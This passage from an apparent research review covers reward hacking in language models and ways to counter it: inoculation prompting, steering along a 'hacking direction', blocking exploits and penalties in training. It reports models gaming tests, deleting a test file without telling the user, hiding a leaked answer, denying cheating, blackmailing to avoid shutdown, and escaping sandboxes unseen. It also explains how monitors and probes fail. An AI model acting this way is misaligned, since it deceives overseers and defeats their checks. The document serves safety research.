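Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They combined several measures of wider misbehavior into one score, where higher is worse. The measures included whether the model would use blackmail to stop the launch of a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

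The result isn't universal. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues, with other models, that found no measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn the same belief before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak favorably of hacking and defended that view in debates. But it then learned to hack faster, and its misbehavior scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of the models without inoculation.

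The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misbehavior instead of breaking it. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hackers to a particular style of ethical reasoning made the model reason that way after it learned to hack. Documents may therefore be better at creating a new association than at removing an old one. Training a model to accept failure could run into a similar problem. The model might agree in conversation that a failed test is no disaster but behave no differently on a hard task.

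Inoculation can reduce hacking itself when the model learns from fixed examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. For some copies, the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test. On ordinary prompts, these copies hacked less and solved more problems correctly than copies trained without the request. Unrelated instructions helped much less, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

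The likely reason is that the prompts in the examples asked for the hacks, so the model learned to hack when asked instead of by default. In reinforcement learning, however, the model has to find the hacks itself, and permission can make it start sooner. Hacking rates during such training are also measured with the permission in the prompt, so they don't show how often the model would hack without it.

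#### When the permission comes back

If a model learns to misbehave only when it has permission, wording similar to that permission could bring the misbehavior back. Dubiński and colleagues found this in several experiments. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that can make a model adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, using an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. The inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the prompt was present during testing. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some models.

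That example is extreme, and the effect was weaker under conditions closer to those used for Claude. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original training prompt 21.6% of the time when it had learned from another model's responses, but 11.6% when it had learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4% to 3.1%. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the size of the risk for a model like Claude is uncertain.

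*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a variant that ties the misbehavior to an invented word. Every prompt containing the word increased misbehavior, and prompts that negated the training instruction often did too.

A user might tell a coding agent to "just make the tests pass". This resembles permission to hack, and a model inoculated with similar wording might treat it that way. Inoculation prompting therefore looks useful for limiting the damage when developers can't find every loophole in their training tasks, but it doesn't reliably make a model hack less.

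### Training on reasons

Both reappraisals depend on reasons, and a model may need to learn those reasons as well as the right behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which an assistant didn't take the unethical option. Misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values. The best version of this training reduced misbehavior to about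 3%. Results were similar when all the datasets had the same number of transcripts.

Training on scenarios that closely resemble the test may improve behavior only on the test, so Kutasov and colleagues also wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on these conversations matched the improvement from the largest set of test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader check for misbehavior. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%.

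Sample reasoning from the blackmail scenario suggests what might have changed. Before the training, a model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and argued that it could not fulfill its duty to serve American interests if the company shut it down. This is close to an appeal to a higher loyalty. After training on the advice conversations, the model rejected blackmail and accepted that the company had a right to replace it, in effect accepting failure. These are selected examples, though, and the model's explanation may not have determined its choice.

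#### Examples of healthy regulation

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on about 12,000 stories about an AI with good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed even-tempered in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts. Adding these stories to the other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

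It isn't clear that the psychological content was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well. A comparison with equally long stories about AIs that behave well but show no emotional skills would help answer this.

In separate experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so these experiments don't show what would happen if it rewarded hacks. Kutasov and colleagues say they aren't claiming that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

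Anthropic's post on emotion concepts proposes intervening earlier, by adding more examples of healthy emotional regulation, such as resilience under pressure, to the pretraining text, because emotion vectors seem to come largely from that text. Later training changes how active the vectors are. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, it increased the activity of "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased that of "exasperated". The post reports no experiment on this idea, or on its proposal to break the link between failed tests and desperation.

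The mental-health stories are the closest thing to a test so far, but the model was trained on them after pretraining, and the researchers measured misbehavior instead of emotion vectors. A test aimed at reward hacking could use two sets of stories about programmers who can't get their code to pass. The programmer would stay equally calm in both, but report that a test is wrong in one set and hard-code the expected answer in the other. If composure is what reduces hacking, both sets should reduce it on impossible tasks. If accepting failure is what reduces it, only the honest set should work, even if "desperate" activity falls equally with both.

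## Acting on the response

A model may still come close to hacking after a developer has repaired its tasks and taught it that failure is acceptable. The developer can then change the model's activations as it moves toward the hack, or block the command that would carry out the hack. The developer can also penalize the hack during training, which comes too late to stop it but may make later hacks rarer.

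Late intervention may be more useful with a model than with a person. A person who hides a frown still feels disgust, but the harm in reward hacking is the act itself, so blocking the hack stops the broken code from going any further.

### A direction that separates hacking from declining

Meek and colleagues tested late interventions on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. They started with 103 transcripts of the model working on ImpossibleBench tasks with contradictory tests. Of these transcripts, 42 contained hacks. GLM-5, another language model, labeled the transcripts roughly sentence by sentence. It labeled passages "hacking" if Qwen pursued a hack, and "declining" if Qwen refused to cheat or settled for an honest solution that would fail.

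The researchers then built a direction from 24 of the transcripts with hacks:

1. Within each transcript, they averaged the activations over the hacking passages and subtracted the average over the rest of the reasoning. The mean of these differences across transcripts is the hacking vector.
2. They built a declining vector in the same way.
3. They scaled both vectors to a length of 1 and subtracted the declining vector from the hacking vector.

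The result is the *hacking direction*. A high projection along it means the model's reasoning looks more like pursuing a hack than declining one.

The subtraction matters because the hacking and declining vectors overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.35. If the horizontal axis represents what they share and the vertical axis represents what separates them, the hacking vector is (0.82, 0.57) and the declining vector is (0.82, −0.57). Each vector's horizontal component is larger than its vertical one, and subtracting one vector from the other leaves only the vertical part.

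Meek and colleagues suggest that the shared part reflects the end of a stretch of reasoning, perhaps including pressure to finish. To check this, they used turns in which the model neither hacked nor declined, and compared activations shortly before it acted with earlier ones. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shared part, so much of the overlap seems to reflect being close to acting. A model can reach this point without pressure, for example when its work is going well.

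If the shared part includes pressure to finish, the subtraction has removed that pressure from the hacking direction. Capping the direction would then change how the model finishes but leave the pressure unchanged.

### How much steering reduced hacking

The researchers tested each intervention on 30 impossible tasks and their original, solvable versions. They ran every task twice per condition, for 60 runs on impossible tasks and 60 on solvable ones. The table shows some of the settings they tried.

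| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written specification | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap on the hacking direction, threshold 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap on the hacking direction, threshold −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap on the hacking direction, threshold −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant push away from hacking, strength 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
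| Optimized vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

The written specification is a list of nine principles in the prompt. They forbid gaming the tests, give the model an acceptable way to fail by telling it to report impossible tasks, and rank honest failure above dishonest success. The prompt also tells the model to check its plan against the principles after every failed test, when pressure might be rising. The specification worked about as well as steering and needed no access to activations, although a user's message can override it.

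The researchers also tried to turn the specification into a steering vector, using passages in which the model cited the principles. Applying a floor along this vector reduced hacking to 10% at best, while adding the vector throughout reduced it to 3%.

The researchers used a different method to make the optimized vector. They collected 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack, and wrote honest alternatives such as "I should not cheat here." They then adjusted a vector, without changing the model's parameters, until adding it made the alternatives more likely and the originals less likely. The alternatives also said the model should submit its honest attempt if the task was impossible. The vector may therefore have helped the model accept failure as well as reject hacking, which would explain why honest submissions rose so much.

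The rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% could easily be chance. With 60 runs, the 90% confidence intervals were 65–83% and 72–88%. The model solved 77% of tasks with a slightly weaker version of the same vector and 72% with a slightly stronger one. Finding no hacks in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

A run can also end badly without hacking. With a threshold of −12, the cap eliminated hacking, but only 75% of runs ended in an honest submission. The rest had neither a recorded hack nor an honest submission, for example because the model never submitted anything.

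Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On 309 requests that told the model how a grader would score its answer, pushing the model away from the hacking direction reduced score gaming from 42% to 28%. A new optimized vector, trained on sentences that only rejected cheating, reduced it to 6%. But the share of empty, unfinished or repetitive answers rose from 4% to 11%.

These results come from one model and one main set of tasks. The researchers built the direction from only 24 transcripts, and the model judge's hacking labels agreed only moderately well with human ones. A University of California, San Diego thesis, *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, reports a much larger loss in legitimate performance from subtracting a cheating direction on ImpossibleBench. Cheating fell from 7.8% to 1.0%, but the share of tasks solved legitimately fell from 23.3% to 13.5%. The method can work, but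 a developer would have to measure how much it reduces legitimate performance for each model.

### Sudden spikes or early commitment

The best time to intervene depends on whether a hack builds up slowly or arises suddenly. After seeing projections fluctuate just before a hack, Meek and colleagues compared two ways of summarizing a short window of tokens, the average projection and the highest one.

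Suppose the projection is 1 for nine tokens and 11 for the tenth. The average is 2, the same as if all ten tokens were at 2, but the maximum is 11. A slow drift would raise both measures, whereas a brief spike mainly raises the maximum. In the transcripts, the maximum consistently predicted better than the average that the model was about to write a hack. This is some evidence for spikes, and it was a reason to try capping.

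The steering results don't settle where to intervene, because a constant push away from hacking worked about as well as a cap. The caps that eliminated hacking also had low thresholds, so they changed more of the reasoning than just the highest peaks.

Other studies find signs of hacking much earlier. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) deleted each action from a transcript in turn and measured how much a detector's score changed. In transcripts with hacks, about 54% of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the run. Agents typically inspected the tests first and exploited them later.

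The San Diego thesis also reports an experiment that steered the model only while it processed the prompt. This reduced cheating from 7.8% to 3.8%, and to zero on the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat. The thesis concludes that the commitment to cheat forms mostly at this stage. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found no general rise in hacking-related activity before risky actions by agents in a simulated household.

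Early signs and late spikes may both be real. A student who learns where the answer key is kept at the start of an exam is more likely to cheat, but may not decide to use it until the last ten minutes. Similarly, inspecting the tests could make a hack possible, and a later spike could mark the moment the model chooses it. A cap might intervene at that moment, but a monitor that checked only for spikes would miss earlier opportunities to intervene.

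Spikes along the hacking direction are also compatible with a slow rise in "desperate" activity. Repeated failure might gradually make a model more likely to consider hacking, even if it does so only briefly each time. Measuring both directions in the same transcripts would show whether the spikes become higher or more frequent as "desperate" activity rises.

### Targeting hacking or desperation

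The direction that Meek and colleagues capped represents hacking, not desperation. They used an interpretability tool to find the words most closely associated with it, which included "trick", "disguised" and "cunning". In stories where a character has to answer an awkward question, strong steering toward hacking raised the share of characters who lied from 33% to 56%, while equally strong steering away lowered it only to 27%.

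Capping this direction can therefore work whether or not desperation contributes to hacking, just as a teacher can stop a student from copying whether the student is panicking or bored. To learn whether affect is the right target, researchers need to compare this direction with the desperation direction in the same model.

Researchers could build a "desperate" vector from stories and a hacking direction from transcripts, then give the model impossible tasks under five conditions: no cap, a cap on each direction alone, caps on both, and a cap on a random direction. The caps should change the activations by similar amounts, which the researchers could check using Meek and colleagues' method of measuring an edit's size relative to the ordinary variation in a model's activations. They should record the activations' projections onto both directions throughout, count honest submissions as well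 as hacks, and separate hacks on the first attempt from hacks after repeated failure.

If desperation leads to hacking, capping "desperate" activity should reduce both the spikes along the hacking direction and the hacks. Capping the hacking direction should reduce the hacks but could leave "desperate" activity high. If capping "desperate" activity changes neither the spikes nor the hacks, desperation is probably only a side effect of failure. Capping it might instead prevent only the hacks that follow repeated failure, in which case it would be worth using on long, difficult tasks.

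No published study appears to have made this comparison on reward hacking in a large model. The closest work is *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a LessWrong post about Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed an executive in 67% of unsteered runs. The post describes a "decision" direction, found by comparing runs in which the model was about to blackmail with runs in which it was about to hold back. Subtracting this direction lowered blackmail only to 53–60%, a difference that could be chance. Removing the direction from every layer eliminated blackmail, but only because the model wrote gibberish.

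A direction from "calm" to "desperate" had a much larger effect. Steering toward calm lowered blackmail to 13% with every output still coherent, and steering toward desperation raised it to 80%. At twice the strength, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of outputs coherent, whereas random directions of the same size made every output incoherent. This suggests that steering toward calm didn't reduce blackmail just by disrupting the model in general.

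The comparison has serious weaknesses. It used only 15 to 20 runs per condition and applied the two directions at different layers and on different scales. The directions also overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75, but about 0.66 of each one's length was still at right angles to the other. The effect could come from that component or from a better choice of layer and strength. The post reports only about 50% confidence in the emotional interpretation.

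*Emotion steering moves cheat*, the rejected LessWrong post on Gemma-2-2B, reports a similar contrast on coding tasks. Steering with emotion vectors changed the cheating rate, sometimes the wrong way, but subtracting directions that predicted cheating had little consistent effect. The post's labels are weak, so these results are only a reason to run a better experiment.

These results differ from those of Meek and colleagues, whose hacking direction worked well. A direction that predicts misbehavior evidently doesn't always control it, so a developer has to test each candidate by steering with it. The blackmail result somewhat supports targeting affect, but it is too uncertain to justify choosing "desperate" over a hacking direction that already works.

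### Blocking the action

A developer can also inspect each command before it runs, without changing the model's activations. A filter that blocks suspicious edits acts on the model's response, but it works only if it detects the hack. Making test files read-only, by contrast, changes the task before the model responds.

Wilhelm and Kao argue that a hacking-like state may have no effect on behavior when no exploit is available. They trained several versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They then tested agents in a simulated household where the agents could choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished.

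The version trained only on hacking examples had the highest average hacking score from an activation monitor, 0.97 out of 1, but exploited the environment in only 1.9% of its steps. A version trained on an equal mixture scored 0.89 and exploited it in 45% of steps. Blocking every high-scoring step would therefore have stopped a lot of harmless behavior. The monitor predicted exploits somewhat better when it also used the model's uncertainty about its next word. It makes more sense for a filter to examine the proposed action as well as the activations.

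A blocked model may also look for another exploit. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) saw a version of this during training. They gave two small models write access to the code that tested their solutions. Both models tried to rewrite the tests almost immediately, but these attempts mostly failed. The models then turned to honest solutions, found few that worked, and returned to hacking with more success.

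Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they earned from honest work. On easier problems, one model never returned to hacking, although the other did. Both returned sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* likewise found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking.

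These patterns developed over many training steps, so they don't show how a model would react to a filter within a single task. But they suggest that blocking a hack works better when the model also has an honest way to succeed. On an impossible task, a filter could return a message such as "You may stop and report the conflicting test" instead of only an error.

Blocking the exploit throughout training greatly reduced hacking, even after the block was removed. Wu and Tang trained the same models without write access, then gave them access during testing. These models hacked only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% for the versions trained with access. The models trained without access also solved more problems, probably because they had spent their training on honest solutions.

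### Penalizing hacks during training

Developers can't always remove an exploit from training, but they may be able to detect when a model uses it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward each time it detected a hack during training. This reduced hacking while largely preserving performance on the task. Hacking also fell on other coding tests. For one Qwen model, it dropped from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

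The penalty can also depend on the model's activations. Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences about topics other than coding. For each attempt at a problem, they calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeded the average for that problem. If z was positive, the more effective version of their method changed the reward to:

new reward = reward × (1 − 2 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ))

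A successful hack earned 3.5 points. If its shortcut score was one standard deviation above average, the penalty lowered that reward to about −1.6, so training made that kind of attempt less likely. An honest solution with the same shortcut score would lose its reward too, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the direction. But when the models couldn't rewrite the tests during training, the penalty barely affected how many problems they solved.

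For models that could rewrite the tests, the penalty reduced hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. Suppressing the shortcut direction while the models generated their training attempts was less effective, leaving hacking rates at 72.3% and 53.4%. Wu and Tang attribute this to suppression not being part of the calculation that updates the parameters, so the models could still learn to hack without relying on that direction. This is a reason to treat a cap as protection during use and not to count on it to prevent a model from learning to hack.

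A penalty could act even earlier. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) identified three precursors of hacking that could be read from activations before a model began to hack consistently, and removing the corresponding directions reduced hacking. "Earlier" here refers to the stage of training, not the point within a particular attempt.

Penalizing the visible signs of hacking can remove the signs without stopping the hacking. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), cheating accounted for 4.0% of passing solutions with a penalty based on the model's internal states, compared with 95.9% without a penalty. When the penalty was based on surface features of the text instead, the signs disappeared but cheating returned to 46% of passing attempts during training.

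The second outcome resembles expressive suppression, as when people watching the amputation film hid their disgust but felt no less of it. In both cases, the intervention improved the outward measure it targeted but left the underlying problem in place.

The comparison fails in several ways. A person who suppresses an expression knows they are hiding something and must keep making an effort. Training can hide hacks without any such intention, because it strengthens whatever attempts score well, including hacks that the penalty misses. The effect of training also remains in the model's parameters, whereas a person can relax their face after the film. Finally, the person is hiding a feeling, which may harm nobody, while the hack itself remains behind a clean transcript.

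The comparison to keeping a straight face fits capping less well because capping changes an internal state. It also fits blocking less well because blocking prevents the harmful act instead of hiding it. Penalizing the hacks themselves can also change behavior in a way that keeping a straight face doesn't. This is most likely when the penalty is based on evidence that the solution is wrong, such as failure on hidden tests, and not on how suspicious the model's writing looks.

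## How to tell less misbehavior from hidden misbehavior

If a developer detects fewer hacks after an intervention, the model may be hacking less, or its hacks may have become harder to detect. *Masking* means removing the signs of a state or misdeed without removing the state or misdeed itself. For example, a student whose teacher objects to fidgeting may learn to sit still but keep copying answers.

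To detect masking in a model, researchers have to measure three things separately: its internal state, what its text expresses, and what it does. The text is easy to measure and often agrees with the internal state, but it might not during a hack, when agreement matters most. Anthropic found such agreement when Claude Mythos Preview answered questions about its own circumstances. The emotions another model detected in its answers correlated with the activity of its emotion vectors.

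### When state, text and act come apart

| Distress-like state | Distress in the text | Hack | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Yes | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.5, steered away from "calm" |
| High | No | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.5, steered toward "desperate", in some runs |
| High | Yes | No | Mythos Preview with a broken tool, which ended by apologizing |
| High | No | No | Plausible: an agent trained to sound calm politely reports a faulty test after dozens of failures |
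| Low | No | Yes | Plausible: an agent reads the tests, spots the contradiction and writes a special case at once |
| Low | Yes | No | Plausible: an agent writes "ugh" out of habit while its work is going well |

Visible distress is therefore an unreliable sign of hacking. A monitor that looked for it would raise a false alarm about the broken tool and miss the quiet hacks. The agent that politely reports the faulty test is masking its state but has no misdeed to hide, so the only loss is a clue that something was wrong with the task. The agent that writes a special case at once has no distress to mask, and an emotion probe would miss it too. (A *probe* is a direction or simple classifier that researchers use to read a property from a model's activations.)

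A model's text can also reveal the hack itself to one reader while concealing it from another. In one of Anthropic's training transcripts, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed without mentioning the deletion, so a user who didn't also read its reasoning wouldn't have known about it.

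In another case, an earlier version of the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer but widened the margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". This concealed the leak from anyone reading only the final answer, but it was evident in the visible reasoning.

### Agitated and composed hacking

When Anthropic weakened the "calm" state in Sonnet 4.5, outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." made the model's reward hacks easy to notice. When Anthropic strengthened the "desperate" state, some of the resulting hacks read like careful, ordinary work.

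A tone-based monitor might count capital letters, exclamation marks and phrases such as "I'm stuck". It would flag agitated hacks but miss composed ones, because their text sounds like the text around an honest solution. Using the monitor to filter training examples could make matters worse, because it would remove the agitated hacks and keep the composed ones. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even if the model hacked as often as before.

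However, a transcript can be composed in tone and still mention the shortcut. Anthropic reported only that some of these transcripts had no visible emotional markers, so a monitor that reads for content might still have found the plan to cheat. The researchers also induced the state by steering, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the share of hacks that were composed. The result shows that tone can fail as a warning sign, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

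Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion vectors, so that a spike in desperation or panic prompts a closer look at the model's output. This has an advantage over a list of specific bad behaviors, because desperation can arise in many situations and a list covers only the behaviors someone thought of. Monitoring should catch hacks with high "desperate" activity even when the output reads as composed, but not hacks without that activity.

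This gap could be large. Peiris points out that in Mythos Preview, the feature for unsafe and risky code has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the closest emotion vectors. Squaring 0.13 gives about 0.017, so less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of those vectors. A probe for one of those emotions would barely respond to the feature, although all 171 vectors together might capture more of it. Peiris proposes doing the same calculation for features related to concealment, which would require no new experiments.

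### Whether training away expression teaches concealment

Anthropic argues that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to hide its internal states. The argument can be broken into steps:

1. Training rewards text that sounds calm.
2. The model can earn that reward by becoming less distressed, or by keeping the distress out of its text.
3. If it learns to keep the distress out of its text, the distress can still influence what it does.
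4. Having learned to hide one thing about itself, the model may start to hide others, such as its hacks.

This is a hypothesis, since Anthropic's post reports no experiment that trained expression away and then looked for concealment. The best evidence on the second step goes against it, because when training made Gemma calmer, its internal signs of distress fell along with the visible ones. Soligo and colleagues still warn that hidden emotions could become a bigger problem in more capable models. They suggest Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't strategically control what it expresses when its internal state is strong. A model with more control might respond differently to the same training.

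The general worry has some support from the experiments that penalized visible signs of hacking, where the signs disappeared but the hacking continued. However, those penalties targeted signs of misconduct, not signs of emotion.

The fourth step is the most speculative. A nurse who stays composed in an emergency isn't deceiving anyone, and is no more likely to falsify a patient's chart. A model's composure becomes misleading when someone treats its text as a report of its state, as developers do when they check its visible reasoning for warning signs. Soligo and colleagues are particularly cautious about training that targets this reasoning, because it could remove a useful signal without fixing the cause. Developers could reduce the risk by rewarding calm only in the final answer, although the habit might spread to the reasoning.

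### A test for masking

The following procedure would help tell a real reduction in hacking from masking. Researchers should run it with and without the intervention, on the same mix of impossible and solvable tasks.

1. Judge the work with checks the model can't access, such as hidden tests and a comparison of the files before and after the run.
2. Measure the internal state with a probe that nobody used to train the model or choose the intervention.
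3. Record expression separately, including signs of distress, any mention of the hack in the reasoning, and whether the model tells the user.
4. Try loopholes that nobody used while developing the intervention.
5. Remove the intervention and measure everything again.

Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for the first step. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Monitors that look for cheating also miss some of it. AISI estimated how much its monitor missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

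Evidence from outside the transcript can be more reliable than the transcript itself. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's cyber evaluations impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, which didn't depend on how the model described its actions.

The second step matters because a probe used in training becomes one more target the model is trained to satisfy. Anthropic never used its features as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. Even a probe kept out of training needs careful interpretation, because a high "desperate" reading could come from a user's panicked message.

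Testing the model on new loopholes shows whether it has become less willing to hack or has only learned which exploits get caught. If it stops editing test files but starts writing special cases for the tests, an evaluation that checks only for edited files will count this as an improvement.

Developers can easily switch off a prompt or steering and see what changes. If outbursts return but the hacking rate never changed, the intervention affected only the text. Training can't be removed this way, so researchers have to compare the model with a copy saved before training. They should also try prompts that resemble the training instructions, since these can bring back behavior that seemed to have gone.

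A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview recognized an evaluation in 7.6% of its turns in simulated audits, usually without saying so, but in just seven of about 2,700 turns in ordinary coding sessions. When the researchers suppressed directions related to this awareness in an early version of the model, some kinds of misbehavior increased moderately. Tests for masking should therefore use tasks that look as much like ordinary work as possible.

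### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 400 impossible tasks, trains it to stay calm, and then tests it on another 400. All the numbers here are invented. Outbursts fall by 90% and hacks by 10%. The last column gives the change in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Runs with | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outburst | 200 (50%) | 20 (5%) | −45 (−50 to −40) |
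| A hack | 160 (40%) | 144 (36%) | −4 (−11 to +3) |
| A hack and an outburst | 120 (30%) | 8 (2%) | −28 (−33 to −23) |
| A hack but no outburst | 40 (10%) | 136 (34%) | +24 (+19 to +29) |
| High "desperate" activity | 240 (60%) | 220 (55%) | −5 (−12 to +2) |

The training made most of the hacks harder to notice and may not have prevented any. A monitor that reads tone would catch 120 hacks before the training and 8 afterward, an apparent improvement of 93%, but quiet hacks more than tripled, from 40 to 136.

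The interval for hacks comes from the standard error of the difference between the two rates:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 400 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 400) ≈ 0.034

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.7 points on either side of the 4-point drop, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 3. Detecting a real 4-point drop 80% of the time would take about 2,300 runs in each condition. If the developer ran 20 tasks 20 times each instead of 400 different tasks once each, the uncertainty would probably be larger, because runs on the same task tend to have similar results.

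The hidden checks can also miss hacks. If they caught 90% of hacks both before and after the training, the true totals would be about 178 and 160, still a 10% fall. But if the training also made hacks subtler, so that the checks caught only 80% afterward, the true total after training would be about 180, and the apparent drop would come entirely from worse detection. The developer should therefore estimate the miss rate separately for each condition.

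The "desperate" readings barely changed, which suggests that the training taught the model to keep distress out of its text. If they had fallen from 240 runs to 40 while hacking stayed the same, the training would have calmed the model, but desperation probably wouldn't have been the main cause of its hacks. The developer would still have a hacking problem in either case.

### The decline of visible reasoning

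Researchers have often caught hacks by reading a model's visible reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. According to AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

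One of these properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Special-casing a faulty test takes far less thought than even the 6-minute problems, so earlier models could probably already plan a simple hack without writing it down.

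Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted.

Monitoring actions instead of reasoning has limits too. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all its runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of them. The version tested was a prerelease with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

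OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links these trends to how developers build models. Pretrained models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase models' control over what their written reasoning reveals. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

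The case of the deleted test file suggests that reasoning text can leave out a lot. Mythos Preview never mentioned grading, but Anthropic's activation verbalizer, which translates activations into sentences, described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The verbalizer's output can include made-up details, though, and the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of a grader. Anthropic also didn't test whether these apparent thoughts influenced the deletion.

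### Probes that lose their meaning

If visible reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on probes. But training can change how a model represents a state, so an old probe may no longer detect it. Suppose a model represents desperation along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is (3, 4). A probe that projects the activation onto that direction gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If training moves the representation to the direction (0.8, −0.6), equally strong desperation produces the activation (4, −3). The old probe's output is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0.

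Training a model against a probe can teach it to hide misbehavior from that probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmful content as a training signal for language models. With fixed probes, the models learned to shift their activations to the harmless side but still gave harmful answers. With probes updated throughout training, harmful answers became much less common. New probes could still detect harmful content afterward, so training on probes doesn't always make a model unreadable. The final test should still use a probe that wasn't part of the training.

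Training that doesn't use the probe can also make it useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and correcting for a rotation like the one above recovered only about half of the change. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes can keep working in models trained on another model's outputs. An early run also included models trained by reinforcement learning, but their activations had barely changed, so it couldn't show whether probes keep working after the kind of training that teaches models to hack.

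Where in the text researchers take the reading also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text. Probes transferred well between pretrained and fully trained models at the tokens of the text, but at the position where the model forms its answer, the information was often harder to read after training. A lower "desperate" reading just before a model acts could therefore mean that the signal there is harder to read, not that the state is weaker. Taking readings at the failed tests as well would help distinguish these possibilities.

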